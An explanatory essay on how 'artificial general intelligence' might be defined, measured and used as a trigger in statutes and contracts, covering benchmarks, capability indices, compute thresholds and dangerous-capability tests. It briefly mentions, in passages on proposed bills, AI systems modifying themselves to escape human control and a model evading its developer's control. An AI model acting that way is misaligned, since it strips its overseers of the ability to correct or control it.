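The US Congress put "artificial general intelligence" into law in December 2025, as part of the annual defence act. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) required the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee of senior officials by 1 April 2026, under the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must plan for AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must also study which technologies could lead to AGI and whether adversaries are pursuing it. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, and the section expires at the end of that year.

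The phrase "artificial general intelligence" occurs four times in section 1535, but Congress did not define it. The section defines only "artificial intelligence", by reference to an earlier defence act, and "innovation ecosystem", a regional network of companies, universities and public bodies.

The omission does little harm because nobody gains or loses a right when AGI arrives, and the committee's deadlines are calendar dates. Its subject includes systems that only "approach" AGI, so it can study a powerful model without first agreeing on whether to call it AGI. If an admiral thinks AGI means a machine that can do any office job and a general thinks it means one that can run a military campaign, the committee can plan for both, though this takes some extra staff time.

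If Congress made it a crime to sell an AGI system to the Pentagon without a licence, a company would have to know before selling a new model whether it needed one. One officer's definition of AGI might require a licence and another's might not, and a compromise between them would not help, because the sale is either a crime or it isn't. American courts can strike down a criminal law if it is too vague for ordinary people to tell what it forbids. Even if the law survived, cautious companies would apply for licences they did not need, while bolder ones would risk selling without one.

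Vagueness is still a problem in a planning law, because a committee could write a thin report about chatbots and say that it had covered AGI, and Congress would struggle to dispute that. Congress limited the problem by listing subjects that the committee has to examine, such as AI agents, computer chips modelled on the brain, and the infrastructure that future systems will need. A reader can check the report against that list without knowing what AGI is. Congress also asked for measurable goals.

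### A bill that defines superintelligence

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which defines "artificial superintelligence" as a system that can work autonomously for long periods in open-ended settings, can match or exceed people across most domains or tasks, and might be able to change itself in ways that escape human control. The second criterion is close to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter and, like the charter, leaves "most" undefined. The third depends on what a system *might* do, so a developer could dispute indefinitely whether a system meets it.

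The bill's penalties depend on computing power, not on this definition. Developers of systems trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power could be fined at least $1 million a day for deploying them without taking part in a federal testing programme. The bill refers to superintelligence where it directs officials to study how AI might develop and to advise Congress, so a disagreement about the word would affect their report but not the fines.

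## Can AI systems be given a measure of general intelligence?

AGI would be easier to use as a trigger in contracts and statutes if someone could measure it as dependably as psychologists measure IQ. Researchers have proposed several measures, but they mean different things by "general". Some mean doing many tasks as well as people do, and others mean learning unfamiliar tasks quickly. Others use the word in Spearman's sense, for a factor that different tests have in common.

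### Levels of AGI

The best-known comparison with people comes from a Google DeepMind team that included Shane Legg. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rated AI systems on performance and generality. They defined five levels of performance above "No AI":

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
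| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

A system at any level can be narrow or general. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was superhuman but narrow. The chatbots of 2023 were general but only Emerging, because they matched skilled adults at short essays and simple coding but not at most other tasks. No system had reached Competent AGI, the level Morris and colleagues thought closest to what most people meant by "AGI".

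Morris and colleagues counted a system as general at a given level if it reached that level on most cognitive tasks, but they did not list the tasks or say how many were enough. They expected the share to be very high but below 100 per cent, since people also fail at some things. A system that performs at the Competent level on 85 out of 100 tasks would be a Competent AGI under an 80 per cent rule but not under a 90 per cent rule. They also did not propose a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems.

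Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that generality comes in degrees and proposed five, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). More degrees would describe systems better, but someone would still have to decide which degree counts as AGI.

In March 2026, DeepMind researchers returned to the problem with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), which divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition. It proposes giving AI systems and people the same unpublished tasks, having a third party check the results, and reporting a profile of ten percentiles instead of one score. The profiles it presents are of imaginary systems. Many of the necessary tests did not exist, particularly for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, so Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced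 a public competition to build them.

The two DeepMind proposals use different comparison groups, which can change the result a great deal. The 2023 proposal compares an AI system with adults who have the relevant skill, while the 2026 proposal compares it with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. Suppose one adult in ten in that sample can program, and an AI system programs better than half of those who can and everyone who can't. It is at the 50th percentile of programmers but the 95th percentile of the sample. Its programming would be rated Competent under the 2023 proposal, but its percentile under the 2026 proposal would be high enough for an Expert rating.

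A requirement to do well at everything is also stricter than it sounds, because few people would meet it. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties as able to match at least half of the human sample. But if people's scores on the faculties follow bell curves and correlate with one another at 0.5, only one person in 11 is above the median on all ten.

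### The ten-domain score

The most detailed published scores come from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), written by a team of 33 led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. The paper defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. It adapts the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities into ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system needs all 100 points to count as AGI.

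| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

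The total doesn't show how widely GPT-5's scores varied, from full marks in mathematics to none for storing new memories. An office worker with that profile might analyse a client's accounts perfectly and have no memory of the client the next day.

A score of 57 does not mean that GPT-5 was 57 per cent of the way to AGI, because the remaining 43 points could be much harder or much easier to gain than the first 57. The total also depends on the decision to weight the domains equally. If knowledge, reading and mathematics counted for 20 points each and the other seven domains shared the remaining 40, GPT-5 would have scored 74.

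The weights matter unless the cut-off is 100, which requires full marks in every domain. With equal weights, a system that could not store any new memories could still score 90.

Hendrycks and colleagues specified kinds of task rather than fixed questions, and let testers use the best evaluations available at the time. That makes the answers harder to memorise, but two careful testers could choose different questions and award different scores. Testers also have to decide what counts as part of the system. If a chatbot saves notes about its users and rereads them, a tester examining the whole product might give it some credit for memory, while one examining only the underlying model would not. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its tools, although they admit that this is like judging a person more intelligent for having a calculator.

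### Learning efficiency and ARC-AGI

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that tests of skill don't measure intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough training data. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026) describe Chollet's alternative of measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. For example, two programs might play an unfamiliar card game equally well, one after ten million practice games and the other after fifty. An ordinary test would give them the same score, but Chollet would call the second far more intelligent.

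Each puzzle in Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The designers aim for puzzles that people find easy and that a system cannot solve by memorising. According to Aguilera Briones, developers overcame the first version by using more computing power, so the designers built a second version to resist that. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 per cent of the private puzzles, but that figure is no guide to the leading models of late 2026.

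When developers beat a benchmark, replacing it with a new version keeps the test difficult, but scores on the old and new versions are not comparable. Aguilera Briones also reports the objection that ARC-AGI may measure a talent for one kind of puzzle. A similar problem arose in human testing, where the Cattell battery's pattern puzzles gave a somewhat different g factor from broader batteries.

### A g factor for machines

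Other researchers have asked whether AI systems' scores contain a general factor, as people's do. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) found that among 591 language models given 12 tests, those that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. A general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance in scores, compared with 40 to 50 per cent in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor that accounted for 75 per cent of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

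Gignac has proposed using "AGI" for this pattern of correlations instead of a level of ability. That is close to what psychologists mean by general intelligence, a dimension on which everyone falls somewhere, high or low. But it makes the term useless for deciding whether AGI has been achieved. A group of models that are all bad at everything will have a strong general factor if some are worse than others across the board, while a group of brilliant specialists may have none.

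The machine factor may also mainly reflect model size, meaning the number of adjustable values in a model's network. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found that the dominant factor in a large set of benchmark results seemed to stand mainly for size. Bigger models do better on nearly everything, just as older children have both larger vocabularies and larger feet. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, which in turn influence the scores. It fitted the results better than ordinary factor analysis, without requiring the dominant factor.

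Model size is probably not the whole explanation, since Ilić and Gignac found that its benefits diminished as models grew. They also found that tests of knowledge and tests of reading and writing formed a single factor. Psychologists separate these abilities in people, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues score them as two domains. Machine abilities may therefore divide up differently from human ones.

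### How progress inflates the correlations

A general factor can also appear when models from different years are analyzed together, because average scores rise over time. Suppose developers release a batch of models each year for three years, and the average score on both a coding test and a history test is 20 in the first year, 50 in the second and 80 in the third. Within each year, the two scores are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 10, so a model's coding score can't be used to predict how its history score compares with those of other models released that year.

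If we pool the three years, differences between the yearly averages contribute a variance of (30² + 0 + 30²) / 3 = 600 to each test, and the two tests share all of it. Differences between models of the same year add another 100 to each test, which the tests do not share. The correlation is therefore 600 / 700, or 0.86. With five such tests, a single factor would account for 89 per cent of the variance, even though no model has any general ability apart from the advantage of being newer.

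Psychologists would get a similar result if they tested children aged five, ten and fifteen together. IQ tests avoid this by comparing each child only with others of the same age.

David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute examined this problem in 2026. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 major models released between 2019 and 2025, although 58 per cent of the possible scores were missing. Only 19 models had scores on all five of the main benchmarks. For those 19, the first principal component (the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variance) accounted for 90 per cent of the variance.

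Krakauer then removed the time trend by comparing each model's score with the score expected for its release date. The first component's share fell to 77 per cent, so progress over time had inflated the general factor but did not account for all of it. The remaining factor could still partly reflect model size, since companies release large and small models at the same time.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened as developers have moved from simply building bigger models to specialising. The evidence is a separate analysis of four benchmarks in successive periods:

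| Period | Models | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period began with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering. The fall to 64 per cent rests on only four models, and Krakauer treats it as a description that needs more data. Such a figure can prove little. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models at random, the first component still reached 64 per cent about one time in 20, and it would do so more often with four models.

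The earlier fall, from 92 to 80 per cent, is based on more models and also appears on five benchmarks, where the share drops from 92 to 77 per cent. Krakauer attributes it to real differences in how companies built their models. Another possible cause is that scores on the older benchmarks had bunched near the top. When nearly every model scores over 90 per cent, the remaining differences are small, and more of them come from chance and errors in the answer key. Correlations then weaken for much the same reason that they weaken among employees already selected by test score.

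### Capability indices

A capability index combines a system's results on many benchmarks into one number. A simple average won't do, because old and new models have rarely taken the same tests, and 60 per cent on a hard benchmark may be a better result than 90 per cent on an easy one. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, borrowed a solution from the item-response models that psychologists use to predict a person's chance of answering a question correctly. They estimate the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, using this formula:

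expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and e is about 2.718. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 per cent. If a is 1, a model 2 units above the difficulty scores 88 per cent and one 2 units below it scores 12 per cent.

Suppose an old model scores 50 per cent on an easy benchmark and a new model scores 88 per cent on a hard one. Neither has been tested on the other benchmark, but a third model scored 88 per cent on the easy one and 50 per cent on the hard one. If a equals 1 for both benchmarks and we set the old model's capability at 0, the third model's capability is 2 and the new model's is 4. The formula then predicts that the new model would score 98 per cent on the easy benchmark and the old model 12 per cent on the hard one,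 both of which a tester can check.

The method works poorly on very easy and very hard benchmarks. On the easy benchmark, a model with a capability of 5 would score 99.3 per cent and a model at 4 would score 98.2 per cent, so a few faulty questions could reverse their order. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think their estimates probably overstate how difficult these benchmarks are.

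The scale has no natural zero either. We could add 100 to every capability and every difficulty without changing any predictions. A capability of 104 would then mean what 4 meant before, and we couldn't tell from either number how the model compares with a person. Researchers could add people to the data to make that comparison, but they would have to decide which people to include.

A single index also assumes that models differ mainly in one way. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at history can have the same index as a model with the opposite strengths. This matters little as long as a strong general factor exists, but if Krakauer is right that the factor is weakening, it is a problem for every such index.

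### The conditions that helped human tests

Intelligence tests for people compare each person with a large and fairly stable population, but AI researchers have to decide which models count as members of the population. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public website, but many were slight variations on one another. They removed near-duplicates, then models that had disappeared from the site, then models with similar names and the same size, which left 591. Their results were much the same with larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415, which suggests that the general factor they found does not depend much on which models are removed. But a model's percentile would still not be meaningful, because anyone could raise it by uploading a thousand copies of a worse model.

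Unlike parents and teachers, who rarely organise a child's whole upbringing around an IQ test, AI developers choose their training data and know which benchmarks customers will look at. Kearns lists several ways this can distort scores. Test questions sometimes appear in training data, and models memorise the answers. Large companies have also reported their results selectively on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. Using unpublished questions helps prevent memorisation, but only until the questions become public.

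Publishers revise IQ tests every decade or two. Leading AI benchmarks often become too easy within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND. Krakauer says it usually takes months. Researchers therefore have little time to find out what a benchmark predicts before they must replace it.

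Comparisons with people also require measurement invariance, which holds when a score means the same thing for a machine as for a person. Aguilera Briones points out that a long record of testing humans does not establish this. Repeating a string of digits is a reasonable test of a person's short-term memory, but a language model can copy the digits from its input. Changing the names in an arithmetic problem makes little difference to a child who understands the arithmetic, but Kearns cites studies in which such changes shifted models' scores drastically. The original problems may therefore have measured familiarity with the wording as well as arithmetic.

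One advantage of testing machines is that a tester can run the same version of a model repeatedly from the same starting point. A person who took the same IQ test a hundred times would get tired and remember the questions. If a model has an 80 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, its score has a standard error of 4 percentage points on 100 independent questions and 0.4 points on 10,000. Burnell and colleagues warn that results on long tasks can vary wildly from one attempt to the next. Testers can reduce this error by paying for more attempts, but that would not show whether the test measures general intelligence.

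Testers of human intelligence checked their tests partly against outside outcomes such as job performance and survival. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict how much work an AI system will automate, and Burnell and colleagues warn that cognitive tests cannot replace testing a system on the actual work it will do. A company could test a system on that work and compare the results with its cognitive scores, much as Thurstone wanted employers to check new tests against performance on the job.

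### One model and several verdicts

GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, but the published evidence about it and other systems of its time shows how much whether an AI system counts as generally intelligent depends on the definition.

| What the definition requires | Verdict on GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Outperforming a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks | Yes, if the tasks include enough mathematics and writing |
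| Full marks in all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains | No, it scored 57 |
| Matching the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks (Competent AGI) | Probably not, though Morris and colleagues set no pass mark |
| Learning unfamiliar tasks about as efficiently as people | Not shown by the 2025 ARC-AGI competition |
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Undecided without evidence about the whole economy |

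The first two definitions compare the system with a well-educated adult. Aguilera Briones regards this comparison as the main source of confusion in claims that AGI has arrived. Someone can point to tasks on which a model beats an educated adult and conclude that it has matched the adult, although matching the adult requires the model to do well in every domain.

Supporters of the looser definition can reasonably reply that if a system can already do most of what an educated adult is paid to do, it should not be denied the name because it fails at memory tests or coloured puzzles. Aguilera Briones accepts this argument as legitimate, but it is about which definition to adopt, and more test results would not settle that.

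He also rated how suitable the definitions are for settling disputes, using five criteria, such as whether a definition can be turned into a test and whether it specifies which people to compare AI systems with. No definition got the top rating on all five. The definition that systems could meet most easily was also the vaguest about which people to compare them with and the easiest to adjust after the results were in.

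Skill at one job is even weaker evidence of general intelligence. Fletcher and Vu Khan report that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has suggested that some models may already have reached a kind of AGI, noting that Claude codes about as well as the company's best engineers. On DeepMind's scale, that would be evidence of Expert or Exceptional performance at coding, but coding is only one of the many tasks a general system has to do.

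Two well-known definitions of AGI are two levels apart on the same scale. Legg has described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris and colleagues place that definition at the Competent level and the one in OpenAI's charter at Exceptional. Brockman's reference to the "AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra could therefore have been correct under Legg's definition but not under OpenAI's.

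## What could a workable trigger be built from?

People drafting a contract or statute can choose one of the conflicting definitions of AGI in advance and specify a test for it, or they can leave the term vague and let someone decide when the question comes up. Legal scholars studied this choice long before it arose for AI, mostly in the context of speeding drivers and company takeovers.

### What vagueness costs

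In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the Harvard legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that a rule costs more to write, because lawmakers have to work out in advance what it requires, while a standard costs more to apply. Suppose a rule costs $2 million to research and $10,000 to apply to each case, while a standard costs $100,000 to write and $200,000 to apply to each case. The standard is far cheaper if there is only one case, but after ten cases each has cost $2.1 million.

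Drivers speed millions of times a year, so a numerical speed limit is soon worth the effort of setting it. An AGI clause takes effect at most once, which seems to favour a standard. Kaplow also considered the burden on people who have to plan before anyone decides whether a standard has been met, as investors in OpenAI and Microsoft did for years, and that burden is a reason to prefer a precise rule.

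Robert Scott and George Triantis made a similar argument about contracts in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (2006). The parties can pay lawyers to negotiate a precise term, or they can write a vague one and pay to prove their case in court if they end up in a dispute. If precise drafting costs $3 million and a lawsuit over a vague term would cost $20 million, the vague term is cheaper if the chance of a lawsuit is below 15 per cent. Microsoft's executives regarded AGI as a fantasy in 2019, so they would have put the chance much lower than that, but by 2025 they could not have done so. Scott and Triantis added that parties can make a future lawsuit more predictable by agreeing in advance who must prove what, and how convincingly.

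Albert Choi and Triantis went further in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* (2010), arguing that parties may prefer a vague term even if a precise one costs nothing to write. Agreements to buy a company usually let the buyer withdraw if the company suffers a "material adverse change" before the sale closes. The lawyers could specify a 20 per cent fall in sales, but then a buyer with second thoughts could use a harmless fall of that size to withdraw. Under the vague term, a buyer who withdraws has to expect an expensive lawsuit, which discourages buyers with weak grounds from withdrawing.

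This works less well for AGI. Legal costs deter weak claims only if they are large compared with the prize. If a declaration of AGI would save a company $10 billion a year, a 5 per cent chance of success is worth $500 million in the first year, and a legal bill of $50 million would not deter it.

### The case for leaving AGI as a standard

A standard is harder to game than a numerical threshold. A developer whose licence depends on scoring 80 per cent on a named test can aim for 79 or 81, whichever is more profitable. This would be much harder if experts chose their own questions after seeing the model.

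A standard can also cover systems that nobody foresaw. OpenAI and Microsoft's 2019 contract seems to require a single system that outperforms people at most valuable work, and its drafters were probably not thinking of hundreds of AI agents working as a team. Experts applying the standard can consider what the whole team can do, whereas a test written in 2019 for one model answering one question at a time might offer no way to score the team.

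Judges routinely apply open terms, such as whether an invention would have been obvious to a skilled engineer. In *Hall*, the Supreme Court preferred a fuller look at the prisoner to a strict IQ cut-off. A vague word causes trouble only in doubtful cases, and nobody needs a definition of baldness to classify a man with no hair. If AI systems improve quickly, the doubtful period may be short. If experts disagree for 18 months before they all accept that AGI has arrived, and $10 billion a year is at stake, the vagueness puts $15 billion in dispute. That may be much less than the whole contract is worth.

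### The case against it

That last argument assumes that experts disagree only about how capable a system is. Many also disagree about what AGI means, as Aguilera Briones's comparison of definitions showed. A more capable model would not necessarily lead them to agree.

This makes the choice of experts very important. Suppose that 40 per cent of the eligible experts hold a loose definition, which a certain model meets, and 60 per cent hold a strict one, which it does not. A panel of five chosen at random will have a majority for the loose definition about 32 per cent of the time. With a panel of 15, the figure is still 21 per cent. Even if the experts agreed on every fact about the model, the verdict would depend on who was chosen. Real panels are rarely chosen at random. If each company names two members and those four choose a chair, the chair may well cast the deciding vote.

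Neutral experts are also scarce. Many of the people who best understand the leading models work for a developer, own shares in one, or rely on one for research funding or access to its systems. Courts face this problem with medical witnesses too, but there are many more doctors than specialists in frontier AI.

Open terms become predictable when judges have decided enough cases. In 2001 a Delaware court held that a material adverse change has to threaten a company's earnings over a long period, not just for a bad quarter or two. Delaware judges did not let a buyer withdraw on that ground until 2018, when Fresenius abandoned its purchase of the drug maker Akorn after Akorn's profits collapsed. By then, lawyers had 17 years of decisions to reason from. No court has decided a case on AGI, and a clause that takes effect once will produce only one decision, which will come too late to help the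 parties who agreed to the clause.

The parties can make a panel more predictable by giving it a definition, a list of evidence to consider and a deadline. Each of these makes the standard more like a rule.

### Hurricanes, pandemics and drug approvals

Other industries write triggers for events that are rare, expensive and hard to define. A government, for example, can issue a catastrophe bond against hurricanes. Investors put up the money in advance and earn interest on it. They get it back when the bond ends unless a hurricane comes, in which case the government keeps it.

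Many of these bonds pay out based on a physical measurement instead of an estimate of the damage. Jamaica's $150 million bond used the air pressure at a storm's centre as it passed through zones around the island. Hurricane Beryl seriously damaged Jamaica in July 2024, but the pressure had not fallen low enough, so Jamaica received nothing. Hurricane Melissa triggered the full payment in October 2025. Like the farmer whose rain gauge misses the drought, Jamaica accepted the risk of an uncompensated loss in exchange for a quick decision on payment that neither side could influence.

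The World Bank's pandemic bonds of 2017 had a more complicated trigger. Payment depended on the number of deaths, the number of countries affected, the time since the outbreak began and how fast cases were growing. Each condition was sensible by itself, but each could delay or prevent payment. An Ebola outbreak that started in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo without triggering the bonds, because they required at least 20 deaths in a second country. The bonds did pay out for Covid-19, but only in April 2020, more than a month after the World Health Organization had declared a pandemic.

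Drug companies use a regulator's decision as the trigger. When Bristol Myers Squibb bought Celgene in 2019, it promised Celgene's shareholders an extra $9 a share if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved each of three drugs by a set date. The FDA approved one of them, a cancer treatment, on 5 February 2021, 36 days after its deadline, so the shareholders missed out on about $6.4 billion. Investors sued, alleging that Bristol Myers Squibb had deliberately delayed the process, which it denied. Nobody disputed when the FDA had approved the drug, but the company in charge of the application stood to save money if approval came late.

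No regulator certifies AGI. If Congress created a regulator that had to approve advanced models before release, companies could tie payments to its approvals, as drug companies do with drug approvals. But an approval would show only that officials considered a model safe enough to release, and a less capable model might be approved more easily than a highly capable one.

### Profit

The $100 billion profit test in Microsoft's contract was weak largely because it used profit to stand in for AGI. Profit is a better trigger when the parties care about profit itself. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed such an arrangement in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). AI companies would promise, well before they knew which of them would succeed, to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could explain them.

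The proposal measures profit as a share of the world's total output and uses a sliding scale. In one illustrative schedule, a company gives nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of output, 20 per cent of those between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything above that. If world output is $120 trillion a year, a company starts giving when its profit passes $120 billion. A company that made $130 billion would owe $100 million, and one that made $2 trillion would owe about $171 billion.

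The sliding scale removes most of the reason to fight over the threshold. An accountant who moves $1 billion of profit from just above the line to just below it saves the company only $10 million. Under a clause that ends a valuable licence at exactly $100 billion, moving the same sum could be worth billions. Drafters do not need a single cut-off where a right can be divided, as money can.

A company can still keep its reported profit low by reinvesting what it earns or by booking profits in a subsidiary that never signed the promise. Profit would also be a poor trigger for a safety duty, because a dangerous model can cause harm long before it earns anything.

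### Training compute

Legislators have preferred triggers based on computing power, or compute, measured as the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate this number before training begins. For the most common type of language model, it is roughly six times the number of adjustable values in the network, multiplied by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. Training a model with 300 billion adjustable values on 20 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

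The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI signed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The model in the example would be covered in Europe but not in California.

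These thresholds work as filters. A legislature that wants to catch dangerous models but can't yet define them can require paperwork from everyone who trains a very large model. Flagging a harmless model is a less serious mistake than missing a dangerous one, because the developer loses only some time and, under the EU law, can try to rebut the presumption.

A disclosure in December 2026 showed that California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations often misses frontier models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), reported that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the disclosure as adding that many used "considerably less", and notes that the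 figure includes the later stages of training. California counts those stages too, so the comparison is fair. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that Anthropic's very largest models may still have crossed the threshold, since the disclosure says only "most".

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that regulators can miss capable models if they rely only on a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had called that figure a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. A company has little reason to invent a claim that brings more of its own models under regulation, although this claim also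 advertises Anthropic's efficiency to customers.

A lower compute threshold stays useful for longer, but it still goes out of date. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by three quarters each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ next year and about 6 × 10²⁴ the year after, which is below both thresholds. A regulator can keep up by revising the figure. The European Commission can amend its threshold, and California's technology department has to review the state's definitions every year. Two companies with a ten-year contract have no official to revise the figure for them, and one of them will always prefer the old number.

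### Specific dangerous capabilities

Many safety frameworks use a model's ability to do one harmful thing as a trigger. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives the example of helping people with basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons. To test for this, an evaluator can ask novices to carry out a harmless simulation of the main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how many in each group succeed.

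The condition is much clearer than "AGI", but its measurement still has a margin of error. Suppose that 10 of 100 novices succeed without the model and 25 of another 100 succeed with it. The model appears to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 25. If the framework sets its limit at 10 points, the experiment cannot show whether the model exceeds it. A larger experiment would narrow the interval, but it would take longer and require several hundred more novices.

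Developers have also relied on tests to show that a model is *not* dangerous. This works as long as the model fails them, since a model that fails an easy task is unlikely to manage a much harder one, just as a child who can't add fractions won't be designing bridges. If the model passes, it may or may not have the more dangerous ability. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) reports that by early 2026 the best models were reaching the top of such tests, including a well-known set of software tasks from the evaluation organisation METR. In November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. Drafters therefore have to choose between a trigger that requires proof of danger, which will tend to fire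 too late, and one that requires proof of safety, which will stop models that may be harmless.

A legislature can base a trigger on the harm a model could cause rather than on its ability. In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

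The two figures fix the size of the harm but not how likely it has to be, so this is less of a rule than it looks. A model with a 1 per cent chance of enabling an attack that kills 10,000 people may or may not pose an "imminent risk" of killing more than 50, and a developer's lawyers would argue that it does not. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that the draft arguably makes it harder to stop a dangerous release than it already is.

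### Dates and staged reviews

A date needs no measurement. Nobody can dispute whether 31 December 2032 has arrived, and neither party can bring it forward. OpenAI and Microsoft settled on dates for this reason after trying a board's declaration, a profit figure and a panel. Governments also use dates. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the White House's task force on superintelligence gave frontier developers in December 2026 until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

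The drawback is that a date doesn't track progress in AI. If the parties want a licence to last until machines can do most paid work, and choose 2032 as their best guess, they could be wrong by many years in either direction. They can limit the damage with staged reviews, for example by meeting every January to decide whether the next year's terms should change. A review works only if the contract sets out what happens when they fail to agree, because otherwise the party that likes the current terms can refuse to change them.

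### The five designs compared

The five designs do very differently on the requirements that the farmer's rainfall policy met.

| Design | Condition | Evidence in time? | Cut-off | Who decides | Ease of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | As clear as the definition it is given | Yes, with a deadline and access to the model | A vote | The panel | Depends on who picks the members |
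| Profit | Clear, under named accounting rules | Months after the fact | Exact | An auditor | Moderate: firms can shift or delay profit |
| Training compute | Clear, once the counting rules are settled | Before or during training | Exact | The developer, unless someone checks | Hard to fake if audited, but better algorithms erode it |
| Dangerous capability | Clear for one ability | Weeks or months of testing | Exact, with a margin of error | The developer or an outside tester | Moderate: depends on secret tests and honest effort |
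| Fixed date | Clear | Always | Exact | Nobody needs to | None |

A fixed date meets the five requirements best, but the list omits whether the condition tracks what the parties care about. A good panel does this best and a date does it worst, so the drafters have to decide how much relevance to give up for certainty. A government that wants early warning of dangerous models can tolerate a crude filter such as compute, because a false alarm does it little harm, but a company that stands to lose a licence can't accept that risk of error.

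### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, three serious bills on frontier AI were circulating in Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

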